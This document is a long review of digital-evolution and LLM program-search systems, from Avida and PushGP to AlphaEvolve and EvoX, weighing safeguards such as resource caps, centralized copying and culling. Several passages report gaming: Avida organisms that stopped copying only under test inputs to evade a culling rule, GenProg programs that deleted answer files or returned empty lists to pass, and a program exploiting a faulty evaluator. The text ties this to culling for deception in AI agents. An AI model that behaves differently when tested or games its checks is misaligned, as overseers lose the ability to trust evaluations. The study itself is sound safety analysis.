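In the 2003 experiment, a function earned the same reward however many organisms performed it. Cooper and Ofria had already studied an alternative in 2002 in which each organism that uses a resource leaves less for the others. *Natural Niching* (Goings, 2010) explains the design and works out its arithmetic.

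Each function has its own resource, which flows in at a constant rate. In Goings's version, 1% of the stock drains away in each unit of time, so with an inflow of 100 units an unused resource builds up to 10,000. The first organism able to use it finds a large supply. Once many organisms are using it, each gets about

A = I × T / N

units in its lifetime, where I is the inflow, T is the length of a lifetime and N is the number of users. The reward becomes 2 to the power A × n. In Goings's experiments on EQU, A could not exceed 1.

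Suppose the inflow is 100 per unit of time and a lifetime is 6.3 units of time, which is typical. Each resource then supplies 630 units per lifetime. If no more than 630 organisms perform EQU, each gets a full unit and runs 32 times as fast. If all 3,600 perform it, each gets 0.175 units and runs only 1.8 times as fast. A mutant that performs a neglected function then has an advantage, which shrinks as its descendants multiply. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. It can keep several types in a population indefinitely, because each type does better when it is rare.

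In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues tested how resource supply affects diversity. They gave each population nine resources, one per function, and varied the inflow over six orders of magnitude, from about 0.1 to 100,000 units per unit of time. They ran 25 populations at each setting and held each population at 3,000 organisms. Every run began with a single type of organism that could perform none of the functions. They counted species by grouping organisms according to how closely related they were.

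The number of species was highest at intermediate resource inflow. When resources were very scarce, the reward for a function was too small to make performing it worthwhile, so the organisms lived on the basic energy that every organism received. When resources were very abundant, no type could deplete its own supply, so being rare brought no benefit and the type that copied itself fastest took over.

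In one run at an inflow of 1,000, six species evolved, and each used more of at least one resource than any other species did. Chow and colleagues also checked that a species could recover from low numbers, as the explanation predicts. In later Avida experiments, reported in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, such communities were remarkably stable over thousands of generations.

But Chow and colleagues saw at most six species in any run, and the average number levelled off with time. Limited resources made the populations more varied but not open-ended. The designer had listed nine ways for organisms to earn rewards, and the populations evolved to use some of them.

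### Does the variety improve capability?

Goings repeated the EQU experiment in a later version of Avida, with 100 populations per setting, and counted how many could perform EQU at the end.

| Setting | Populations performing EQU, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unlimited resources, standard rewards | 21 |
| Unlimited resources, much larger reward for EQU | 48 |
| Unlimited resources, steeper rewards for harder functions generally | 56 |
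| Separate limited resources, inflow 1,000 | 24 |
| Separate limited resources, inflow 100 | 79 |
| Separate limited resources, inflow 10 | 67 |

At an inflow of 100, limits on separate resources nearly quadrupled the success rate. Much of the benefit seems to come from how scarcity changes the rewards. Organisms usually lose two or three simpler functions when they gain EQU. This can leave them worse off when resources are unlimited, but when resources are limited, the unused stock of EQU's resource more than makes up for the loss. A designer can get some of the same effect by making the rewards steeper, which raised the count of successes from 21 to 56.

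Goings attributes the remaining gap, from 56 to 79, to diversity, which may be right. In runs where the software blocked mutations that would produce EQU and only counted them, they arose more than three times as often with limited resources. But by the end of the ordinary runs, almost as many populations had found EQU at some point with unlimited resources as with limited ones. Many had lost it again. So the limits helped populations find EQU earlier and, above all, keep it.

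Populations at an inflow of 10 were more diverse than those at 100 but did worse, apparently because each organism performed too few functions to have the parts for EQU. When Goings rewarded organisms for at most three functions each, the two settings had nearly equal results, at 64 and 63.

Goings also built a simplified version of Avida in which organisms didn't copy themselves. Instead, the software copied them according to an explicit fitness function. The task was to match three target strings of 24 bits. With unlimited rewards, each population of 200 ended up matching only one target. With a limited resource attached to each target, about a third of the population matched each one. An experimenter can therefore centralize copying and still get the variety that comes from competition for separate resources.

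### A cap on the whole pool

Every Avida run described so far had a capped resource pool, including the runs with "unlimited" resources, where only the rewards were unlimited. A run by Lenski and colleagues executed about 10.8 billion instructions regardless of what evolved, because the population and the processing time per organism were both fixed. A cap by itself therefore does not have the same effect as the nine separate supplies that Chow and colleagues used.

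The difference is in what the organisms compete for. Suppose an experimenter has 900 hours of processor time. Every candidate could compete for all 900 hours, or the experimenter could reserve 100 hours for each of nine skills. Both plans use the same total time, but only the second rewards a candidate for having a skill that the others lack. Goings cites the ecologist David Tilman's result that, in a well-mixed environment with no other interactions, the number of species that can coexist is at most the number of limiting resources. A single shared pool should therefore end with only one species.

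The "no other interactions" condition is important. Parasites kept more types alive in Tierra's single shared memory, and they had a similar effect on Zaman and colleagues' hosts, which shared one resource. The last common ancestor of the surviving hosts typically lived 70% of the way into runs without parasites but 3% of the way into runs with them, so with parasites, distinct lineages had coexisted for almost the whole run.

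It is harder to say how much a total cap reduces capability, because these experiments did not vary the total while holding everything else fixed. Geb provides better evidence, and there complexity rose only slowly as the limits were raised. A total cap lowers running costs and lets the experimenter know them in advance. With separate limits, the experimenter needs to know more, both to decide what should have its own supply and to set the inflow within a useful range, which depends on how fast organisms reproduce and how much each can take.

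The cap's effectiveness also depends on where the experimenter enforces it. In Avida the scheduler enforces it, and an organism can raise its own share only at the expense of the others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a weaker arrangement in GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. To prevent runaway computation, the researchers had written a limit on processor use into the fitness function. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which were useless but met the limit because they used no processor time.

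### The organisms that stopped copying under test

Avida normally removes organisms at random, but an experimenter can add an explicit culling rule. Lehman and colleagues include an example of such a rule in their collection of first-hand accounts of surprises in digital evolution. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate their robustness to harmful mutations from the benefits of faster copying, so he tried to stop copying from getting faster.

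Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant into an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed constant at first, as intended, but then began to rise.

Ofria eventually found that the test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, while inputs in the main environment varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. They appeared not to reproduce in the test, so the rule spared them, and back in the main population they copied themselves faster than their parents had. This required no foresight, because the rule deleted every fast copier that copied quickly in the test and left only those that did not.

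He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose because the organisms now randomized whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit afterwards.

More testing would have reduced the problem without removing it. Ten independent tests would take ten times as much computation and let that organism through about once in a thousand attempts. But an organism that performed the task one time in ten would still pass all ten tests 35% of the time, although it would also gain less from the task.

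The method that finally worked tracked copying rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. It probably worked because an organism can behave differently in a separate test with little loss, but cannot hide fast copying from its lineage's record without giving up the advantage of copying fast.

Culling never took much computing. A test has to follow a mutant for about one life cycle, so even testing every newborn would only roughly double the computing. Making the rule reliable was harder. It took three designs, with a period of confusion in between, to control one easily measured trait in very simple programs. Ofria could see that the first two designs had failed because he could compare the test results with copying rates in the main population. With the test results alone, the rule would have seemed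 to work perfectly. This is one anecdote, not a measured study, but a trait like deceptiveness in AI agents would be much harder to measure, and a developer trying to cull for it might have no such independent check.

Centralized copying does not solve this problem. GenProg's controller makes all the copies and selects programs by the number of tests they pass, but some programs still passed without doing the intended task. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used it to repair a faulty sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. One program deleted the files, and it and its competitors then all received perfect scores.

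### What a strict culling rule throws away

A reliable rule can also reduce capability if it removes organisms whose descendants would have been valuable. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it could no longer do so. Two of the other 22 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation in the same way. A rule that deleted every organism worse than its parent would have blocked all three of these routes to EQU.

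*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) tested the effect of disallowing harmful mutations in Avida. Populations without this restriction reached higher fitness, because some harmful mutations led to improvements that were otherwise out of reach.

Goings tried a milder rule, which sterilized any mutant that had lost a function without gaining another. With unlimited resources, EQU evolved in 31 of 100 populations under the rule and 21 without it. With limited resources, it evolved in 74 under the rule and 79 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The rule may have done so little damage because it still allowed mutants that only copied themselves more slowly or that exchanged one function for another.

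## Autoconstructive evolution: programs that write their own offspring

Organisms in Tierra and Avida carry copying routines that can mutate, but experiments have not shown clearly whether this makes evolution more capable. Researchers can compare the two approaches more directly in genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves programs to solve a stated problem. They have tried the same problems with fixed code for making offspring and with code that the programs carry and can change.

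### How ordinary genetic programming makes offspring

PushGP, the system behind most of these comparisons, evolves programs in a language called Push. It stores each program as a string of genes, each holding one instruction or constant. In a standard run, a controller tests 1,000 programs on a few hundred examples of correct answers. It chooses parents by their results and passes the parents to "operators", the pieces of code that produce offspring. This cycle repeats for up to 300 generations.

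*Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion* (Helmuth, McPhee and Spector, 2018) describes the operators that earlier studies relied on. Mutation replaces each gene with a random one 1% of the time. Alternation copies genes from one parent, with a 1% chance at each step of switching to the other. A child of two 200-gene parents would therefore have about two switches and, if the controller also mutates it, about two new genes. People wrote these operators, and they don't change during a run.

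In *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (2010), Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College, said that researchers had "very little clue about the best way to generate offspring", and pointed out that nature's methods of reproduction had themselves evolved. In autoconstructive evolution, his alternative to having people write the reproduction method, each program contains code that attempts the problem and code that builds its children. Both can change from parent to child, so the method of making offspring can evolve along with the solution.

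### One generation, step by step

*Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system called Pushpop. As a program worked through the test cases, it also produced a potential child for each one. The controller then held tournaments and moved the winners' children into the next generation. Programs could also hold their own tournaments to find mates, and could even use a mate's code to solve the problem. Pushpop solved only simple problems, such as recovering the formula 5x² + x − 2 from examples, and its solutions were hard to understand because the programs depended on one another.

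Spector and colleagues' later system, AutoDoG, separates the two jobs. One generation goes like this:

1. The controller runs every program on the test cases and records its error on each.
2. It picks two parents by "lexicase selection". It shuffles the test cases, keeps only the programs that did best on the first case, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on until one program remains. A program that does very well on a few cases can become a parent even if its average is poor.
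3. It runs one of the two parents again, this time with both parents' genomes available as data. Instructions that read the problem's input now do nothing, while instructions for random numbers, which returned constants during testing, now work. The program can copy, delete, duplicate or randomize genes, and the genome it produces is the child's.
4. It checks the child for diversity and adds it to the next generation if it passes.
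5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the next generation is full.

The designers needed the diversity check because cloning stops evolution. If a fairly good program copies itself exactly, its descendants do the same and soon fill the population. The designers could have applied a built-in mutation operator to the clones, but then the programs would not have had to evolve their own.

Pushpop barred only exact clones. AutoDoG has a stricter rule, which tests how the child will reproduce. The controller runs the child several times, using the child as its own mate, to produce temporary children. These must differ from the child and from one another, and they can't all differ from the child by the same amount. If the child fails, the controller tries a new random program, and if that fails too, it inserts an empty genome.

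This rule shares a weakness with the first culling rule Ofria tried in Avida, because both judge behavior in a special test setting. One of AutoDoG's instructions checks whether two genomes are equal, so a program could in principle vary its children when its mate is identical to itself, as in the test, and make clones otherwise. Spector and colleagues report no such case but acknowledge that passing the test does not guarantee that methods of variation will keep evolving.

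AutoDoG lets the code that makes offspring evolve but keeps parent selection fixed. The designers wrote the test cases and the selection rule, and the controller decides when a program reproduces and how many programs exist. Experimenters therefore keep almost full control over selection, which makes AutoDoG a better test of this one safeguard than Tierra or Avida.

### Success rates against fixed operators

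Much of the testing used a problem called Replace Space With Newline, in which a program must print a text with every space replaced by a line break and return the number of non-space characters. AutoDoG solved it in roughly 5–10% of runs, while the best earlier rate with fixed operators was about 50%. Spector and colleagues did not state how many runs they did.

Spector and Moscovici (2017) reported a much better system in *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution*. Its programs had ready-made instructions for mutating and recombining whole genomes. The controller now also deleted genes from each child at random, 10% by default, so a lineage's genomes would shrink unless its programs kept adding new genes. Parent selection now favored younger lineages.

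Researchers were also improving the fixed operators. Helmuth and colleagues tested a mutation operator that inserts a random gene beside each of 9% of the existing genes, then deletes about 8% of the resulting genes, not necessarily in the same places. The table compares success rates on Replace Space With Newline and on Mirror Image, another problem from the same set of 29. The rates are for success within 300 generations, except for the 2016 figure, which has no stated limit.

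| Method of making offspring | Runs per problem | Replace Space With Newline | Mirror Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older fixed operators | 100 | 58% | 87% |
| Fixed add-and-delete mutation | 100 | 87% | 100% |
| AutoDoG, 2016 | Not stated | 5–10% | Not stated |
| Autoconstruction, 2017 | 20 | 75% | 80% |

With 15 successes in 20 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%, a range that includes both fixed-operator results. All 20 runs had succeeded by generation 628. Spector and Moscovici called their results preliminary. Autoconstruction seems to have come close to ordinary genetic programming on these two problems, but some of the gain probably came from the human-written instructions and the new way of choosing parents. The extra computing was probably modest, since making and checking a child takes a handful of program runs, while scoring it takes a few hundred.

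Autoconstruction at first had a clear advantage on one problem, String Differences. Spector and Moscovici reported that it had found three solutions, while ordinary genetic programming had found none despite many attempts. In a later version of the talk, *Genetic Programming with Autoconstructive Evolution*, Spector (2017) added that ordinary genetic programming had since solved the problem once, using an add-and-delete method that autoconstruction had discovered. However, Helmuth and colleagues contradicted these reports when they left String Differences and three other problems out of their 2018 tests, describing all four as never solved.

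The first program to solve String Differences made its children by adding genes at a rate of about 9.2%, which nearly balanced the controller's 10% deletions. Helmuth and colleagues later tested almost the same combination, 9% additions and 10% deletions, as a fixed operator. It did significantly better than the older operators on 11 of 25 problems and significantly worse on none. So even if evolving the reproduction code produces a better method, the designers can copy that method into a fixed operator. They then need to let the code evolve only while they are looking for the method.

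Spector and colleagues also examined two successful runs, one ordinary and one autoconstructive, to see whether the methods of reproduction had evolved. In the ordinary run, the number of edits separating parent from child stayed below about 200. In the autoconstructive run it reached nearly 2,500, although half of the children were within 20 edits of a parent. Some lineages kept shortening their genomes until almost nothing was left, then died out. The eventual solution descended from a random program that the controller inserted in generation 91 after another program failed the diversity test, which was meant to prevent cloning. This evidence is anecdotal, as Spector and colleagues acknowledge, because they examined only one run of each kind.

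### Why evolved mutation rates end up too low

Avida organisms can also encode their own ways of varying offspring. According to Spector and colleagues, in practice they nearly always copy themselves exactly, and the variation comes from mutations that the platform imposes. Clune and colleagues therefore studied a simpler inherited trait, the mutation rate, in the experiment where fixed rates beat evolving ones by a wide margin.

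Each organism had 100 instructions and a mutation rate that it passed on to its offspring. The offspring's rate had a 50% chance of changing at birth, usually by a few percent. The best fixed rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome. Fifty populations started above it, at 10, and fifty started below it, at 0.001. In the populations that started low, the rate rose for a while but stayed at less than a hundredth of the best rate. In those that started high, the rate fell past the best rate and kept falling.

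The fixed-rate runs help explain this. For the first 50 generations, populations with almost no mutation (0.00001 per genome) had the highest fitness. A rate of 2.2 then did best until about generation 230, when 4.6 overtook it. In the direct contests against organisms that never mutated, the lineage with the best long-term rate died out well before generation 230. The rates still evolved to be too low when Clune and colleagues varied the ancestor, the number of rewarded functions and the stability of the environment, and even when they made increases in the rate more likely than decreases.

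In a made-up example, a controller keeps a population at 2,000 programs, half from a steady lineage that never mutates and half from a variable one. Mutations kill 10% of the variable lineage's offspring, so it leaves 90 survivors for every 100 left by an equal number of steady parents. One in 200,000 of the variable lineage's surviving offspring has an improvement that doubles its rate of reproduction. The variable lineage falls to 26% of the population after 10 generations and disappears after about 73. By then it has produced about 12,700 surviving offspring, so the chance that an improvement appeared is about 6%.

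Now suppose each lineage has its own population of 2,000. The variable lineage still loses 10% of its offspring, but no competitor can replace it, and an improvement appears about once every 100 generations. If ten improvements appear and spread over 1,000 generations, its members reproduce 2¹⁰ × 0.9, or about 920, times as fast as the steady lineage, which hasn't changed. The result also depends on how rare improvements are. If one offspring in 1,000 had an improvement, the first would probably appear within a generation or two, and the variable lineage would usually win even in the shared population.

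Clune and colleagues tested the effect of this waiting time with a simple problem in which organisms had to pass through worse designs to reach a better one. They started two lineages in equal numbers, one with the best mutation rate for the problem, 0.24, and the other with a quarter of that rate. After 300 generations, the best-rate lineage had taken over in 149 of 250 runs and the low-rate lineage in 24. When one member of the best-rate lineage started already past the worse designs, that lineage took over in 242 runs and the low-rate lineage in none.

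They also found that the wider the stretch of bad designs, the higher the best mutation rate was and the lower the evolved rate. Evolved rates were therefore furthest from the best on the problems that most needed mutation. The software copied the organisms in these tests, so centralized copying does not prevent the problem, but freezing the mutation rate does.

Evolved variation does not always shrink in this way. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a simulation of protein evolution by Earl and Deem, in which selection favored larger genetic changes when the environment shifted faster or further. Clune and colleagues found no such effect when they changed the environment in Avida's standard setup, so a changing environment may help only in some systems.

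### A rate that changes under the experimenter's control

Experimenters can keep reproduction code out of the programs' reach and still vary the mutation rate, by using a controller to adjust it. In *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis*, Ni and Spector (2024) compared three ways of setting the mutation rate in PushGP. In the first, the rate was fixed at 10%, the usual setting for add-and-delete mutation. In the second, each program inherited a rate that could evolve. In the third, a controller outside the population tried different rates and learned which worked. They did 50 runs on each of six programming problems and eight formula-fitting problems.

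| How the mutation rate is set | Programming problems solved, of 300 runs | Formulas found, of 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | 137 | 290 |
| Adjusted by the controller | 130 | 260 |
| Inherited and evolving | 71 | 141 |

Ni and Spector's controller succeeded nearly twice as often as the evolving rates because it scored each rate by the largest improvement among its last 100 offspring. A rate could therefore score well despite many failures if it occasionally produced a big success. On the programming problems, the average mutation was harmful at every rate they examined, so any method that favors good average results will push the rate toward zero. Evolving rates did poorly here for the same reason as in Avida.

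The controller also beat the fixed rate on three of the six programming problems, which suggests that adjusting the rate can be worthwhile. The fixed rate still did slightly better overall, but people had already found a good setting for it in earlier research.

### When freezing the code costs something

Ni and Spector's controller can raise or lower a rate, but it cannot create a new kind of mutation. Taylor's main argument for letting organisms carry their own genetic operators is that code written by a designer can modify the reproduction process only in ways the designer provided for. If the reproduction process is part of the organism, the process's capacity for further change can evolve as well. Living things have evolved error correction, genes that direct mutations to particular places, and ways of passing genes between unrelated organisms. Packard and colleagues count this "evolution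 of evolvability" as one of their four kinds of open-endedness.

Freezing the code that makes offspring would not necessarily rule out open-endedness, though. In Taylor's framework, evolvability can also improve through changes in how a genome produces behavior. For example, a program built from separate parts may be easier to improve than a tangled one, even when the same fixed operator mutates both. For larger kinds of novelty, such as flight in a world where creatures could only crawl, Taylor considers the organisms' building blocks and a rich environment most important. Evolvable operators are therefore one of several routes to open-endedness. Spector's experiments show that programs can evolve their own operators, but not that this brings them closer to open-endedness than good fixed operators would.

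Freezing this code probably hurts performance most when designers don't yet know a good way to make offspring. PushGP's designers were in that position for years. Its older operators did much worse than the later add-and-delete mutation, so freezing them meant giving up a lot of performance. Freezing may also hurt performance a little when improvements are easy to reach, as on Clune and colleagues' simplest test problems.

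Freezing protects progress when most changes are harmful and improvements take many generations to appear. Short-term competition then favors the lineages that change least, whether by lowering their mutation rates or by cloning themselves. Most hard problems in these experiments met these conditions, and even AutoDoG needed a rule imposed from outside to keep its programs varying. The balance between harmful and useful changes could be different for coding agents built on language models, because these agents can choose their changes instead of making them at random.

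## AlphaEvolve: program search with all the safeguards in place

PushGP's designers needed years to find a good fixed way of making offspring. Engineers who use a large language model (LLM) have one from the start, because the model can read a program and propose a sensible change. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve on this idea and introduced it in May 2025. Experimenters keep almost complete control over selection in AlphaEvolve, and it has still produced results that mathematicians and engineers use.

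### How AlphaEvolve makes a candidate

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the system and the problems they tried it on. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function. Here the function would run a program, check that its circles don't overlap and return the sum. The user also marks the parts of the starting program that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. A central controller then repeats these steps:

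1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions.
3. It sends the prompt to an LLM, which usually replies with edits: pieces of code to find, and new code to put in their place.
4. It applies the edits to a copy of the parent.
5. It runs the new program through the evaluation function.
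6. It adds the program and its scores to the database if the result is promising.

Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of LLM samples are enough, whereas FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions.

In much of the mathematical work, the evolving programs were search procedures. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement found so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this approach saves money because calling an LLM is expensive, but running the search programs it writes is cheap.

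### Where the safeguards are

Unlike a Tierra organism, an AlphaEvolve candidate is inert text until the controller runs it, and it has no part in making the next candidate, so centralized copying is the natural design. In the commercial version, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a result enters the database only if the evaluator submits the scores with a matching "lock token". The token is meant to prevent errors and duplicate work when many machines share the job, so ordinary engineering already requires some of this control.

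The controller explicitly culls programs when it selects which ones to store. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version in which only correct, top-ranked programs go back into the database. Users can also order tests by difficulty, which saves computing time because a program that fails the easy tests never reaches the computationally intensive ones.

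The resource cap is the computing budget for the run. The population cannot outgrow it because programs cannot reproduce by themselves. The code that makes offspring and chooses parents is in the controller, where the programs cannot change it. Google tells users that everything outside the markers is "fixed scaffolding it cannot touch".

A candidate can do harm only while it is running, so the evaluation has to take place inside a sandbox. When AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers, candidates ran in a simulator based on historical records, where a bad one could not disrupt real work. The sandbox is still necessary when copying is centralized, as the program that deleted its answer files showed.

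These safeguards cost little compared with the LLM. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), each candidate produced by a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, cost 2.5 to 4 cents in LLM use. Copying a text file adds almost nothing to that. There would also be little benefit in having the programs copy themselves, since the knowledge of how to improve a circle-packing program, for example, is in the LLM and not in the program. This argument is weaker for coding agents that edit themselves, because they do contain such knowledge.

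### Results in 2025 and since

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Larger matrices can be split into 4-by-4 grids of blocks, so the saving compounds. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

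The new rule for assigning data-center jobs recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, which would otherwise sit idle. AlphaEvolve also sped up a set of kernels, low-level routines used to train Google's Gemini models, by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models wrote the code, so this is a small example of an AI system speeding up its own development. People still decided what to deploy, and Novikov and colleagues estimated that such gains take months to feed back into the next version.

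By May 2026, the list was much longer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error, and help in solving several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, which had previously taken people months. In July, Google made it available to all its cloud customers (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

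### What happens when the prompts stop evolving

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on the matrix problem and on a sphere-packing problem. In one, they gave the LLM the same starting program every time instead of earlier candidates, and the results got clearly worse. This shows how much evolution helps, not how much performance is lost by controlling it. In another, they let AlphaEvolve change only the function that measures the program's errors. This also made the results worse, so a user who marks too little code as changeable will lose performance.

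The most relevant ablation concerns the prompts, which are part of the code that makes offspring. In the full system, an LLM suggests instructions and context for future prompts, and these evolve in a separate database much like the programs. The researchers switched this off for the matrix problem, in effect freezing one more part of reproduction. Progress slowed, according to Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*. Novikov and colleagues call every component's contribution significant, but they published only curves averaged over three runs and did not state the size of the loss.

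So this freeze had a drawback, but avoiding it didn't require letting the programs copy themselves or edit their own prompts. The researchers did not test a version with self-copying programs, so the ablations don't directly measure the drawbacks of centralized copying.

### Making more of the loop adaptive

Later systems have unfrozen other parts. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, needed only 150 candidates to beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing slightly. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give each stored program a weight

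w = s × 1 / (1 + N)

where s rises with the program's score and N is the number of offspring it already has. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to w. Of two equally good programs, one with no offspring is therefore five times as likely to be chosen as one with four. This rule did better than always picking the best program, which improved quickly and then stalled.

ShinkaEvolve's parent-selection rule stays fixed during a run, but its choice of LLM adapts. It favors LLMs that have recently produced large improvements, just as Ni and Spector's controller favors mutation rates that have done so. It is unclear how much this helps, because Lange and colleagues call the gain significant in their text but write in the caption to the same experiment that adapting the choice of LLM "slightly improves" performance.

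*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) went further and let parent selection evolve. It starts by choosing parents at random. It checks progress after each tenth of the run, and if the best score has barely moved, an LLM writes a new strategy for choosing parents and for deciding what kind of change to request. The controller tests that the strategy works before adopting it, and the evaluation function and budget stay fixed throughout.

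On a signal-filtering task, EvoX scored 34.1% higher than a version that kept choosing parents at random, which is a weak baseline. It had a smaller lead over GEPA, a rival with a fixed selection method, averaging about 3% higher with one LLM and 19% higher with another. EvoX beat its rivals on most of 196 tasks. On one geometry problem, it spent less than $1 to pass a score that cost OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, $15.40 to reach.

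These comparisons used three runs per system, which may be too few. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran OpenEvolve and two adaptive systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data between cloud providers, EvoX ranked last on a single run but first on the best of 40. They conclude that rankings based on one budget are unreliable. Their results still favor adaptation, since with 40 runs both adaptive systems matched or beat OpenEvolve on four of the five tasks, and the better of the two led by between 0.5% and 20%.

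The fifth task had a faulty evaluator, a kind of failure that none of the safeguards prevents. Programs had to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible, but the evaluator didn't check that all 100 were on the schedule. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one, which gave it more than four times OpenEvolve's best score. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exploited the flaw, so a researcher who ran AdaEvolve once would probably have missed it.

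### Does the evolution add much?

The safeguards matter less for capability if evolution contributes little to it, and developers have rarely checked how much evolution contributes. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search on the same budget.

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two other methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with $20 of LLM use for each. Asking an LLM for many independent programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the LLM a random selection of its earlier working programs, with no preference for good ones, matched or beat it on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts may be partly luck.

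They also found that how people set up a problem can matter more than the search. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

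*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 40 programming-contest problems. For each problem, each method had 600,000 tokens (the units of text in which LLM use is measured), which cost about $4.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated short attempts, each starting from scratch and revised after testing | 54 | 1,560 |
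| FlashEvolve: short attempts, mostly starting from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |
| Many programs, none revised | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, in Xu and colleagues' version | 27 | 1,402 |

Revising a program after seeing its test results helped, but keeping an archive did not. Archived programs took up almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, leaving less money for new candidates. Twenty-seven programs are few for an evolutionary search, so an archive might still be worthwhile in a run with thousands. But even with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve.

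Other evidence favors evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) developed programs that manage mobile networks, allowing 64 LLM proposals per run. With evolution, the programs kept improving throughout the run, while prompting alone gained little after the first few tries. AlphaEvolve's ablation also favored evolution. The benefit probably depends on the problem, the budget, and how good the LLM is. Liu and colleagues found that with a strong enough LLM, even random parent selection made substantial progress on some tasks.

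### Problems without an automatic score

Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automatic evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation. This requirement rules out most laboratory science. It also limits what we can learn about the safeguards from AlphaEvolve, where centralized copying adds little burden partly because the controller can evaluate candidates automatically.

Writing a good evaluation function takes work too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Explicit selection requires this kind of ongoing work, though it should be weighed against the months of engineering that AlphaEvolve sometimes saves.

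Where no automatic score exists, a controller could still make all the copies, but people would have to judge them, which is more practical with fewer candidates. At one minute per candidate, a person would need years to judge FunSearch's million, but only 83 hours to judge 5,000 and two and a half hours to judge the 150 in ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run. A minute is enough to judge a short program but not an agent meant to run a business, whose results might take months to appear and depend on customers outside any sandbox. AlphaEvolve's success is not evidence that the safeguards would take little time or effort for such an agent.

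### Progress from a single prompt

Some of the most impressive AI mathematics of 2026 did not use evolutionary search. In August, OpenAI reported new results on ten major open problems from an internal version of its Astra model. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a statement that the tokens needed to find them would have cost roughly $2,000 in total.

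In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model worked on about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model mostly received a single prompt per problem. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

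These numbers can't be compared directly with AlphaEvolve's, because the problems were different. AlphaEvolve looks for constructions that a computer can score, such as a denser packing. The single-prompt method worked on proofs, which are harder to evolve this way because an evaluator can't easily tell which of two failed proofs is closer to success.

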